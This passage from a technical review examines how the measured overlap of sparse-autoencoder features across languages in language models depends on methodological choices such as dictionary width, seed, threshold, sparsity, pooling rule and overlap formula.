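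The texts also differ. Karne points out that romanized text is largely synthetic and that models rarely encounter it, so romanization makes a text less natural as well as changing its script. Serbian readers, by contrast, see both of their alphabets in everyday life. This objection has some force, but people commonly write Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters, and Verma and colleagues found that their larger models could translate romanized text fairly well, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The type of dictionary may also matter, since Karne applied SAEs to the residual stream and the romanization study applied them to MLP activations.

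Evidence from methods other than sparse dictionaries fits the idea that a model keeps content and script information side by side. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji et al., 2026) used 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its native script and in the romanized form that people actually write. Given activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the two scripts in early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones. Adding the difference between the two scripts' average activations to the residual stream at every layer often switched the script of the model's output while largely preserving the meaning.

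The overlap Karne measured between Serbian scripts also drops sharply near the output. A change of script will therefore look more disruptive in a comparison of late layers than in a comparison of middle layers.

### Counting only the problems a model can solve

Bogdanov and Huang let each model write its own solution in each language, which avoids literal translation. The problems come from a set of 250 grade-school maths questions, available in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They keep a problem only if the model solved it in all six languages and produced a usable chain of reasoning each time, so a low overlap can't be due to a wrong answer in one of the languages.

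The drawback is that every result describes only the model's successes. Bogdanov and Huang acknowledge this and warn against reading their figures as estimates for the full set of problems. The number of problems left also varies by model, from 60 for Llama-3.2-3B to 202 for Qwen3-4B. Even Qwen3-1.7B, from the same family as Qwen3-4B, has 151 left, so a comparison between the two uses different sets of texts.

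Including only problems that a model solves in every language can hide a real difference between models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two translations of a problem share half of their features when the model solves it in every language and a fifth when it doesn't. If both Qwen models followed this rule, the average share over the solved problems would be 0.50 for each. Over all 250 problems, it would be 0.38 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger one.

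The bias could also run the other way. The extra problems that the larger model solves are probably harder, and if harder problems lead to more varied solutions, including them would lower its average. Researchers could deal with both possibilities by reporting one figure for the problems both models solve and another for the full set.

### Which faults depend on the model

Names, dates, punctuation and topic should affect a small and a large model in roughly the same way, since both are given the same texts. Tokenization should too, if they use the same tokenizer. These factors are unlikely to create a gap between models, but, like an unsubtracted baseline, they can make the ratio between two overlaps look smaller than it is.

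Free translation may lower measured sharing more in the larger model. In Karne's earlier study, the feature overlap between English sentences and their paraphrases was lower in the largest Gemma model than in the smallest, possibly because larger models have features that distinguish finer differences in wording. Translation errors could also lower sharing more in the larger model, because a model that handles the language well is more likely to represent the change in meaning. Both effects would make it harder to detect a rise in sharing with model size.

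Larger models have an advantage because they are more competent in the second language, and Karne's Serbian results suggest that this advantage can be big. In three sizes of Gemma 3, he measured how often topic features that fire in English and Russian fail to fire in Serbian. At the deepest layer he tested in each model, with the same system writing the feature descriptions, the failure rate was 54 percent with 1 billion parameters, 33 percent with 12 billion and 26 percent with 27 billion. On English paraphrases, it was between 6 and 10 percent in all three models. The pattern holds in the later layers, but at the earliest layer tested the smallest model had the lowest failure rate on Serbian.

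Most of the gap between the model sizes is therefore specific to the weaker language. For this reason, the measured overlap between English and Serbian would rise with model size even if both models organized well-learned languages in the same way. Chinese is probably far better represented in training data than Serbian, so the effect should be smaller in Anthropic's comparison, though it could still explain part of the gap in the pairs that include Chinese.

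## Dictionary size and feature splitting

The measured overlap between a model's English and Chinese features can change with the number of features in the dictionary, even when the model and the paragraphs stay the same. Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, includes dictionaries with about 16,000 features and others with about 262,000 for the same 27-billion-parameter model. Many features in the wider dictionaries are finer versions of broad features in the narrower ones, and a finer feature may fire in fewer languages.

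### How features split

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a single MLP layer and found feature splitting, in which one feature in a narrow dictionary often corresponds to several more specific features in a wider one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes one of their examples, a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) that became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

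Feature splitting has two possible explanations, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model shares features across languages. The model may have many narrow features pointing in nearly the same direction, which a small dictionary merges because it has too few entries. In that case, the large dictionary is more accurate, and separate features for floods in English and floods in Chinese would mean that the model represents the two separately. Alternatively, the model may have fewer, more basic features, which the SAE combines because the sparsity penalty is lower when one combined feature fires than when two basic ones do. Separate English and Chinese flood features would then be a product of the training objective, and the small dictionary's single flood feature would be closer to how the model works.

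Leask and colleagues found evidence that wider SAEs both capture information that narrower ones miss and represent some of the same information with different features. They took eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from a wider SAE into a narrower one. Features unlike any in the narrower SAE tended to lower the reconstruction error, so the narrower SAE had been missing that information. Features that closely resembled existing ones tended to raise the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice, and they were useful only as replacements. Some of these replacements resembled several features of the narrower SAE at once, which suggests that the wider SAE had combined them.

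Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes.

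They illustrate combination with coloured shapes. A dictionary with three colour features and three shape features needs two active features for a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each pairing of colour and shape, needs only one. The same applies if English, French and Chinese replace the colours, and floods, airports and elections replace the shapes. In the six-feature dictionary, an English flood report and its Chinese translation each activate two features and share one, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/3. In the nine-feature dictionary, each report activates a single, different feature, so the overlap is 0, even though the model hasn't changed. Real dictionaries don't divide up so neatly, but the sparsity penalty favours changes of this kind.

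### Absorption

A related effect, feature absorption, is harder to notice because the broad feature stays in the dictionary and still looks broad. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies an SAE with 16,000 features at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature seems to fire reliably on tokens that begin with S, but it does not fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" has absorbed its role and fires instead. The "short" feature's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount. Removing that component left the "short" feature with no significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

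Absorption occurs when one feature implies another, because the sparsity penalty favors activating fewer features. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for the two properties must activate both whenever the word occurs. If the "short" feature also represents "starts with S", the SAE gets the same reconstruction with one active feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four invented features and an SAE with four entries. When the invented features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside another, the SAE's entry for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, several hundred in all, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary would not be enough to eliminate it.

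Chanin and colleagues studied the spelling of English words, but concepts and the words for them form the same kind of hierarchy. Every occurrence of the English word "flood" is also an occurrence of the concept. If a dictionary has a feature for the English word, training could make that feature represent the concept as well, and the general flood feature would then fire on Chinese text but not on English text. The Jaccard calculation would count two unshared features even though the model represents the concept the same way in both languages. This is most likely in languages whose common words have their own features, which in many dictionaries probably means English.

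### What a split does to the overlap

Take again an English text and its French translation with 10 active features each and 4 in common, for an overlap of 0.25. Moving to a wider dictionary can have any of these effects:

| What happens to one feature | In common | Active on either text | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| A common feature splits into an English and a French version | 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
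| A common feature splits by topic, and one child fires on both texts | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| A common feature splits by topic, and both children fire on both texts | 5 | 17 | 0.29 |
| An English-only feature splits, and both children fire on the English text | 4 | 17 | 0.24 |

Whether the overlap rises or falls therefore depends on how the feature splits. A split by topic can lower the overlap just as a split by language can. If a flood feature splits into one for rivers and one for heavy rain, and the original's wording is closer to rivers while the translation's is closer to rain, each text activates a different new feature and the overlap falls to 0.18.

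The general rule is short. Let $S$ be the number of features active on both texts and $U$ the number active on only one. Then

$$J = \frac{S}{S+U}, \qquad \frac{J}{1-J} = \frac{S}{U}.$$

If a wider dictionary multiplies $S$ by $s$ and $U$ by $u$, then $J/(1-J)$ is multiplied by $s/u$. The overlap falls if $s$ is smaller than $u$ and stays the same if they are equal, however many features are active in total.

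### From 16,000 to 262,000 features

To test the effect of dictionary width, Karne repeated his comparisons of script, wording, language and meaning on Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs with 262,000 features instead of 16,000. The curves of overlap against depth kept almost the same shape, and the four comparisons stayed in the same order, but all the curves moved down by roughly the same amount. Karne shows the drop in a figure but gives no averages for the wider dictionary.

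Karne attributes the drop in overlap to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. That can't be the whole explanation, because losing shared and unshared features in equal proportion would leave the overlap unchanged. A larger proportion of the shared features must have been lost. This would happen if features in the wider dictionary combine content with wording or language, and Leask and colleagues found that wider SAEs do represent similar information with fewer active features. Sparser activation and combined features may therefore be two descriptions of the same change, although Karne doesn't test this.

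Splitting by language can't be the full explanation either, because the curve also fell for the wording comparison, which pairs an English sentence with its English paraphrase. Finer features are probably more sensitive to any change in the surface of a text, including a change of language.

Karne's average overlap of 0.39 between English sentences and Russian paraphrases therefore depends on both Gemma 3 27B and the 16,384-feature dictionary. A wider dictionary gives a lower number for the same model and sentences, and neither number is the true share of features that the model uses across languages. His lower figures on Llama-3.1-8B also depend on the dictionary, which had twice as many features. The extra width may explain some of the difference, but the model family, tokenizer and SAE training method also changed.

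A uniform drop changes the ratio between two overlaps, just as subtracting a baseline does. A claim such as "more than twice the proportion" can therefore depend on dictionary width even when which model ranks higher doesn't.

Karne's qualitative findings are more reliable, because each comes from comparisons within one dictionary. At either dictionary width, switching the script of a Serbian sentence changes the active features less than switching its language does.

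### Equal or scaled widths for two models

A comparison between models needs at least two dictionaries, and a difference in their widths can by itself produce a difference in measured overlap. Suppose each model represents some number $F$ of distinct things and its dictionary has $M$ features. The ratio $M/F$ then roughly measures how finely the dictionary divides the model's content. If finer division lowers the overlap, as in Karne's test, the model with the higher ratio will appear to share less across languages.

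Suppose two models organize languages in exactly the same way, but the small one has 50,000 things to represent and the large one has 200,000. These numbers are invented because nobody knows $F$ for a real model.

| Choice of width | Features per thing, small model | Features per thing, large model | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 for both | 2 | 0.5 | Large model shares more |
| 100,000 and 400,000 | 2 | 2 | No difference |
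| 100,000 and 1,600,000 | 2 | 8 | Large model shares less |

If dictionaries have the same width for every model, sharing appears to rise with model size even when it doesn't. If width grows faster than the model's content, it hides a real rise. The comparison is unbiased only if width grows in proportion to that content.

Equal widths have a second effect that makes the large model look more multilingual than it is. The large model's dictionary has only half a feature for each thing the model represents, so it has to leave some out, and training favours features that reduce the error on many tokens. A feature for floods that works in five languages helps on text in all five, so it is more likely to get an entry than a feature for a quirk of French spelling, which helps only on French.

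The derivation assumes that splitting features lowers the overlap. If wider dictionaries mostly divided features by topic, and several of the resulting features fired in both languages, each bias would reverse. Karne's result is evidence against this for Gemma 3 27B between 16,000 and 262,000 features, but it covers only one model and one pair of widths, and he counted features only at the final token.

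Karne's comparison of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters used 16,384 features for each, so it is biased in favour of larger models. The smallest model's finer dictionary could partly explain why its topic features missed Serbian text most often in the later layers. The cause is unlikely to be that its features are narrower in general, because they should then also fail more often on English paraphrases, and they didn't. The features may still have split specifically between well-represented and rare languages. Karne also points out that when a specific feature fails to fire, a more general one may fire in its place, so a miss doesn't always mean that the model has lost the content.

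Researchers often set the dictionary's width as a multiple of the activation vector's length. This scales the dictionary with the model, but under superposition the number of things the model represents could grow much faster than the vector's length. Memory also limits the width. Harrasse and colleagues gave their own small models dictionaries 32 times as wide as the vector, but had only enough memory for about 4 times with Llama 3.2 1B. The larger model therefore has the relatively narrower dictionary, which would inflate its sharing if levels were compared across models. Harrasse and colleagues' main claim is about how sharing rises and falls through the layers, and Karne's test suggests that this kind of pattern is less sensitive to width.

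Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku is three times as wide as its largest for the smaller model. If Anthropic used those dictionaries, the measured rise in the share of features used across languages is too small if Haiku represents less than three times as much as the smaller model, and too large if it represents more.

Researchers could measure each model at several dictionary widths. If the large model's lowest overlap were above the small model's highest, no pairing of widths within the tested range could reverse the result. It would also be better to compare dictionaries with roughly matching reconstruction error than dictionaries of equal width, though two SAEs with the same error can still divide content into features differently.

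### Dictionaries that differ only by random seed

Even at the right width, the features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed.

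One study paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. It counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these were still easy to interpret, so they weren't simply noise.

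Agreement between seeds fell as the dictionaries became wider or had more active features per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds, because Paulo and Belrose report that absorption increases with longer training, whereas the disagreement decreases.

This is a serious problem for any list of named features said to work in both English and Chinese, since a second SAE might yield a rather different list. The effect on the percentage of shared features is less clear, because that percentage is an average over many features, and two dictionaries with different features could still give nearly the same average. Paulo and Belrose compared features across seeds but didn't measure how the overlap between languages varies, so their study doesn't settle the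 matter. Until someone reports how much the overlap varies between seeds, a difference between two models with one dictionary each has an unknown margin of error. The margin may well be larger for the bigger model, because agreement between seeds was lower there.

Some public collections can't be used to estimate how much the measured overlap varies between seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Harrasse and colleagues list a single seed for their cross-layer transcoders and acknowledge that they haven't fully characterized how sensitive the results are to it. Researchers can address this by training several dictionaries per model with different seeds, measuring the overlap with each, and checking that the gap between models exceeds the spread between seeds.

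*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on four open models of about 1 billion parameters from different families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry represents the same feature in all four. The active features are selected using all four models jointly in half of the training steps and using one randomly chosen model in the rest, so researchers can later apply the dictionary to one model at a time. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the variance in activations as separate SAEs did.

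With a dictionary like this, the overlap between languages would be measured at the same width and seed in every model. But Ognev and colleagues used models of similar size, and comparing models of different sizes would be harder. Their method can add a new model without changing the dictionary, by training only a new encoder and decoder. If someone added a much larger model this way, the dictionary would capture only the content that the large model has in common with the small ones. That content is probably more basic and more widely shared across languages, so the measured overlap for the large model could be too high.

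### The language mix of the training text

The text used to train a dictionary affects which features get an entry. To a rough approximation, the benefit of including feature $i$ is

$$V_i \approx (\Delta_i - \lambda)\sum_{L} w_L\, q_{i,L},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the reconstruction error that the feature removes each time it fires, $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, $w_L$ is the share of the training text in language $L$, and $q_{i,L}$ is how often the feature fires in that language. A feature that fires only in Serbian gets all its value from the Serbian share of the text.

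A language can make up a tiny share of the training text. Karne cites figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in which English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of pages, Russian of 6 to 7 percent and Serbian of 0.2 to 0.27 percent. In a dictionary trained on text in these proportions, a feature specific to Serbian would be worth 150 to 225 times less than an equally useful feature specific to English, while a feature that fires in every language would have no such disadvantage.

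The overlap can rise or fall as a result. Suppose an English text and a Serbian text again have 10 active features each, with 4 in common, for an overlap of 4/16, or 0.25. If the dictionary lacks 3 of the 6 Serbian-only features, the overlap rises to 4/13, or 0.31, because fewer unshared features are counted. If instead the encoder fits English so closely that one of the shared features fails to fire on Serbian, the overlap falls to 3/16, or 0.19. If both happen, the overlap is 3/13, or 0.23, which is close to the original 0.25 even though 4 of the 10 Serbian features go undetected.

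Using the same mix for two models doesn't remove the problem. At equal widths, the larger model's dictionary has less room for rare features, so it will probably leave out more of the features specific to Serbian, and its overlap will rise. This can also look like an increase in sharing with model size.

To avoid this kind of bias, Harrasse and colleagues sampled English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese equally for every model's dictionary, including those for models whose own training text was 90 percent English. A difference between the model trained on 90 percent English and the one trained on 20 percent therefore can't come from the dictionary's language mix.

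However, training a dictionary on equal numbers of tokens per language doesn't give it equal amounts of content. The researchers also trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of text in each language, and it still split Arabic words into small fragments. Karne's Serbian Cyrillic sentences take about 1.7 times as many tokens as their English versions, so a dictionary trained on equal numbers of tokens would get little more than half as much Serbian content as English. Sampling equal numbers of translated sentences would correct this, but it would require more training tokens for languages that the tokenizer handles badly. A balanced mix also covers only the languages in it, so a dictionary trained on these five languages would have much the same problem with Swahili text as a mostly English one has with Serbian.

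## Activation thresholds, sparsity and pooling over tokens

A good feature for floods can be in the dictionary but missing from the active set of a Chinese flood report, because it fired too weakly or on a token that the researcher didn't count. Whether it enters the set depends on the activation threshold, the dictionary's L0 and the rule for combining the tokens of a text. Researchers usually choose these settings once and use them for every language and model in a study.

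### What "above zero" means

Most studies count a feature as active if its value is above zero, but what this means depends on the type of SAE. The criterion is much stricter under JumpReLU, where each feature has to pass its own learned threshold, than under ReLU. With TopK, whether a feature is active also depends on the scores of the other features. A feature with the same score on an English token and a French token can be active on the English token but not the French one, because more features score higher on the French token.

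Karne checked how strict the JumpReLU criterion was in his comparison of English, Russian and Serbian sentences. At layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, the learned thresholds ranged from 201 to 5,198, with a median of 339. Texts had an average of 22.4 active features at the final token, and the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold. Only 11.6 percent of active features were within 10 percent of the threshold, so he concluded that the features counted as active were really engaged and not noise.

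In his earlier study of Serbian scripts, Karne used a cut-off of 0.1 instead of zero. If the thresholds in those dictionaries were also in the hundreds, the two cut-offs would select the same features. Cut-offs don't carry over well from neurons to features. Tang and colleagues set their cut-off for neurons at the 95th percentile of firing frequency, which was 0.505 in Llama 2 70B. For the SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, the same percentile was 0.0007. A cut-off that low excludes almost nothing, so the researchers added two other filters.

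Even the same published dictionaries can produce different active sets. Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, was trained with TopK at $k = 50$ and then converted to JumpReLU. Karne used the converted version, in which the number of active features varies from token to token. Qian and Scherrer describe their Llama dictionaries, from the same collection, as keeping only the $k$ largest features.

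### How a weaker activation becomes a missing feature

Suppose a feature with the median threshold of 339 reaches 360 on an English sentence and 330 on its French translation. Its activation is only 8 percent lower in French, but it counts as active in English and inactive in French. Another feature with the same threshold that reaches 1,800 in English and 345 in French would count as fully shared.

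Karne's figures allow a rough estimate of how much these borderline cases reduce overlap. Suppose a text and its translation activate the same features, except that each feature within 10 percent of its threshold has an even chance of dropping out in the other language. About 1.3 of the 22.4 features on each side would then have no match, giving a Jaccard overlap of about 0.89. Karne measured 0.39 between English sentences and Russian paraphrases, so small fluctuations around the threshold explain little of the missing overlap.

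A general drop in scores in one language would matter far more. Half of the active features fire at less than 1.67 times their thresholds, so if every score were 40 percent lower in Serbian than in English, about half of the features would fall below their thresholds and the overlap would drop to about 0.5, even though the model represented the same things in both languages. This can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes, because if a larger model responds somewhat more strongly to Chinese than a smaller one does, many features could cross their thresholds together, and the shared fraction would rise more sharply than the strength of the response.

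An overlap measure that takes account of activation strength would reduce this problem. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ on the two texts, the weighted Jaccard overlap is

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

Suppose three features, each with a threshold of 339, score 1,800, 500 and 360 in English and 1,500, 520 and 330 in French. The third feature is inactive in French, so the plain Jaccard overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. The weighted version gives 2,000/2,680, or 0.75, because the third feature is weak in English too, but it still treats the French score of 330 as zero. Using the scores from before the threshold is applied raises the result to 0.87, which better describes two very similar responses.

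Weighting lets strong features dominate the sum. A feature with Karne's highest threshold would count at least 15 times as much as one that only just passes the median threshold. Dividing each score by the feature's own threshold would make the scores more comparable. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) uses a weighted Jaccard for a related purpose, comparing the tokens that two languages share. It weights each token by how often it occurs, because the plain version gives rare tokens as much influence as common ones.

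### Selecting features without an activation threshold

*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) avoids a fixed cut-off on activation strength. It averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a sentence and then over a set of parallel sentences. It then ranks the features by the difference between one language and a reference, either English or the average of the other languages. A feature that is slightly weaker in French than in the reference therefore has a small difference instead of being counted as absent. The goal is to find features that steer a model toward a given language, so the method produces a ranking and not a percentage of shared features.

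Overlap can also be measured between lists of top-ranked features, but the result then depends on the length of the lists. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looks for features of informal language by ranking 131,072 features according to how much more often they fire on slang than on literal text. The researchers take the top 100 in each language and treat the features common to the lists as a cross-linguistic core. They acknowledge that removing rarely active features before the ranking, rather than after, would change the size of this core.

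Harrasse and colleagues select features by their effect on the model's answer rather than by how strongly they activate. In their attribution graphs, they keep the features that together account for 80 percent of the effect on the output token's score. This method suits the question of whether two languages use the same features to reach an answer, but it is of little use for studying the many features that represent a paragraph without affecting the next word.

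### Higher L0 raises both the real and the chance overlap

A weaker sparsity penalty gives a dictionary lower thresholds and a higher L0, so weaker activations enter the active set. Some of these activations come from features that already fired strongly in the other language, so counting them raises the overlap between a text and its translation. Others come from broad features that respond weakly to almost any text, so counting them also raises the overlap between unrelated texts.

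The invented figures below show how this could affect a comparison. Both dictionaries analyse the same texts, and the one with the higher L0 activates five times as many features.

| | Lower L0 | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per text | 20 | 100 |
| In common, text and translation | 8 | 50 |
| In common, unrelated texts | 3 | 30 |
| Jaccard overlap, translation | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard overlap, unrelated | 0.08 | 0.18 |
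| Difference | 0.17 | 0.16 |

If these dictionaries came from a small and a large model, the share of features used across languages would seem a third higher in the large model. After subtracting the overlap between unrelated texts, it would be slightly lower than in the small model.

Karne tested the effect of L0 on Gemma-3-27B, using two sets of SAEs with 16,384 features each. The low-L0 SAEs from his main analysis average 10 to 20 active features per token. The high-L0 SAEs gave larger and noisier active sets, but the order of his comparisons and the shape of the curves across layers stayed the same. He plots the curves without reporting averages and tests only one model, so the gap between two models could still depend on L0.

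Comparing his two studies doesn't isolate the effect of L0, because the dictionary width, the sentences and the choice of layers also changed. The earlier study used dictionaries with a medium L0 and 65,536 features. For Gemma-3-27B, the overlap was about 0.16 between unrelated Serbian and English sentences in the earlier study, and 0.13 between unrelated English and Russian sentences in the later one. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts was higher in the later study, at 0.73 compared with 0.65.

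Anthropic's comparison may have this problem, since the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an L0 of 235, compared with 88 for the smaller model's dictionary. Subtracting each model's baseline would correct for part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

Giving both models the same L0 wouldn't necessarily make the comparison fair either. A larger model may need more active features to represent the same token, and cutting Haiku's L0 to 88 would remove its weaker activations, perhaps especially in the languages it handles less well. As with dictionary width, measuring each model at several values of L0 is safer.

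Bogdanov and Huang used TopK SAEs that keep at most 128 features per token in all five models, so the active sets are equal in size and the shared fraction is the number of common features divided by 128. This fraction still ranged from 4–6 percent in Llama-3.2-3B to 87–96 percent in Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma, about 90 percent of the features were shared even when the two languages had different maths problems, so most of the sharing did not depend on the problem.

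For sets of equal size, a shared fraction of 90 percent corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.82, far above Karne's 0.13 for unrelated sentences in a larger Gemma model. L0 may explain part of the gap, since 128 active features out of 10,240 is about nine times as dense as 22 out of 16,384. But Bogdanov and Huang also trained their dictionaries only on solutions to school maths problems, which resemble each other much more than sentences from news and travel writing do. They did not vary L0, so we don't know how much it contributes. Researchers who study sharing across languages have rarely varied L0, and Karne's comparison is a useful exception.

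### Last token, mean or any token

Karne's last-token rule uses one token position per text, regardless of length. It works well if the model has combined the meaning of the sentence by the last token, but it misses features that fired only on earlier words. Anthropic's "active anywhere" rule, also called max pooling, includes those features, but it also includes features that fired only on a single comma.

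Mean pooling gives the same set of features as the "active anywhere" rule if it averages feature activations over a text and keeps every feature above zero. Feature activations are never negative, so the average is above zero exactly when the feature fired on at least one token. To get a different set, a researcher has to apply a higher cut-off or average the model's activation vectors before passing them to the encoder. Averaging the vectors weakens the signal of a feature that fires on one word out of 26, and produces a vector unlike those on which the SAE was trained.

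Karne compared the three pooling rules on Gemma-3-27B. Max pooling saturated near 1.0, so it barely distinguished matching pairs from unrelated ones. Mean pooling ranked the comparisons in the same order as last-token pooling, but its values were erratic across layers. Only last-token pooling clearly separated the comparisons from their baselines, so Karne used it throughout.

Saturation is more likely in longer texts. If a feature fires on a fraction $q$ of tokens, independently each time, it enters the active set of a text with $T$ tokens with probability $1 - (1-q)^T$. A feature that fires on 5 percent of tokens has a 74 percent chance of entering the set with 26 tokens, the average for Karne's English sentences, and a 90 percent chance with 45 tokens, the average for the Serbian Cyrillic ones. A feature that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens has less than a 5 percent chance at either length,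 so the overlap between unrelated texts consists mainly of common features.

This probably doesn't fully explain Karne's result. With 20 active features per token, a sentence of 45 tokens could activate at most 900 of the 16,384 features, and unrelated texts would have to share nearly all of these to give an overlap near 1.0. One possible cause is the special token that many tokenizers add to the start of every text, since any feature that fires on it would belong to every active set. Another is that Karne may have taken the maximum of the model's activation vectors before the encoder, which would create an artificial vector that might activate the same features for almost any text. He doesn't say where he applied the maximum.

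Karne's result therefore need not apply to Anthropic's experiment. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, compared with Karne's 16,384, and narrower features are less likely to fire somewhere in an unrelated text. They also used paragraphs, which should increase saturation, but the axis of their overlap plots only goes up to 0.3, so the overlap is unlikely to be near saturation.

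Bogdanov and Huang took an intermediate approach, comparing activations at matching distances from the end of each solution, up to 500 tokens back. This keeps the number of features equal, but the content at the same distance can differ. At the rates Karne measured for Gemma's tokenizer, 100 tokens cover about 81 words of English and 53 of Russian.

### Longer texts and unequal sets

In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) later reported that the measured overlap between translations rises as the samples get longer. They considered two explanations. Longer texts might collect more spurious weak activations, or features unrelated to meaning, such as ones that track position in the text. Alternatively, the model might build up a fuller representation as it processes more text, and that representation might be more alike across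 languages.

Jermyn and Gurnee compared the feature overlap between the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then between the last sentences. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so spurious activations alone should give similar overlaps. The last sentences overlapped more, but among unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. They took both results as evidence that the model has a richer understanding later in the text.

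The baseline is the more convincing part, because features that track position would also have raised the overlap between unrelated last sentences. The test still doesn't show how much of the rise with length comes from better understanding and how much from having more tokens. If a larger model gains more from context than a smaller one, the gap between them may also depend on length. The claim of "more than twice the proportion" would then hold only for paragraphs about as long as those Anthropic used.

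Unequal set sizes limit the overlap too. If one version of a text activates 200 features and the other 300, the intersection can't exceed 200 and the union can't be smaller than 300. The Jaccard overlap is therefore at most 200/300, or 0.67, even if every feature in the smaller set is also in the larger one. In general,

$$J(A,B) \le \frac{\min(|A|,|B|)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}.$$

If 120 features were in both sets, the overlap would be 120/380, or 0.32, although 60 percent of the smaller set was shared.

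The limit matters most under the "active anywhere" rule, because a language that needs more tokens for the same content can activate more features. If the number of distinct active features grew in proportion to the number of tokens, Karne's averages of 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic would cap the overlap at 0.58. The real cap would be higher, since many features fire repeatedly within a text. Two models with different tokenizers could have different caps for the same pair of languages, and this would look like a difference in how many features the languages share.

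*One Form to Transfer Them All* handles a similar imbalance between collections of text by sampling the same number of tokens in each language and averaging the overlap over several samples. Sampling this way from a text and its translation would give features the same number of chances to fire in both languages, but the sample would cover less of the content in the language with more tokens. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the whole text and reporting the size of both active sets beside the overlap, so that readers can work out the cap on the overlap.

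## Overlap formulas and chance baselines

Suppose an English sentence activates 20 features and its Serbian translation activates 30, with 15 in common. The Jaccard overlap is 15/35, or 43 percent, but the English sentence shares 75 percent of its features and the Serbian one shares 50 percent. A researcher could correctly report any of these numbers as "the proportion of shared features".

### One pair of sets, several fractions

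For active sets $A$ and $B$, the shared fraction is $s = |A \cap B|/|A|$, so it can change when the two languages are swapped. Containment divides by the size of the smaller set instead, which gives 0.75 here in either order. However, containment can give a weak model too high a score. If a model activates only four broad features on a Serbian sentence, and all four are also active on the English version, containment is 1 even though the model has represented very little of the Serbian.

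When both sets have $n$ features, the intersection has $sn$ features and the union has $2n - sn$, so

$$J = \frac{sn}{2n - sn} = \frac{s}{2-s}.$$

Bogdanov and Huang report the shared fraction, which gives higher values than Jaccard overlap for the same sets. The 62 percent at the deepest layer they tested in Qwen3-1.7B corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.45, and Gemma's 90 percent corresponds to 0.82. These conversions are slightly low because they start from averages, and Jaccard overlap rises faster as the shared fraction increases.

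The bend also affects ratios. Between layers 16 and 26 of Qwen3-1.7B, the shared fraction rises from 11.5 to 62.4 percent, a factor of 5.4. The Jaccard overlap rises from about 0.06 to 0.45, a factor of 7.4. In general,

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1} = \frac{J_2}{J_1}\cdot\frac{1+J_1}{1+J_2}.$$

If no overlap is above 0.3, the highest number on the axis of Anthropic's plot, the last factor lies between 0.77 and 1. Switching formulas could then reduce a doubling to a factor of about 1.8 but couldn't make the difference disappear, although a different treatment of the baseline can.

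### Chance overlap if every feature were equally common

Ecologists use the same intersection-over-union formula to ask whether two species tend to live at the same sites. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* tests the result against a null model in which the two species occur independently. For language models, texts correspond to species and features to sites.

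Suppose each of $M$ features has the same probability $p = n/M$ of firing on a text, independently of the others. A fraction $p$ of one text's features will then also fire on the other by chance, so the expected overlap is roughly

$$J_0 \approx \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

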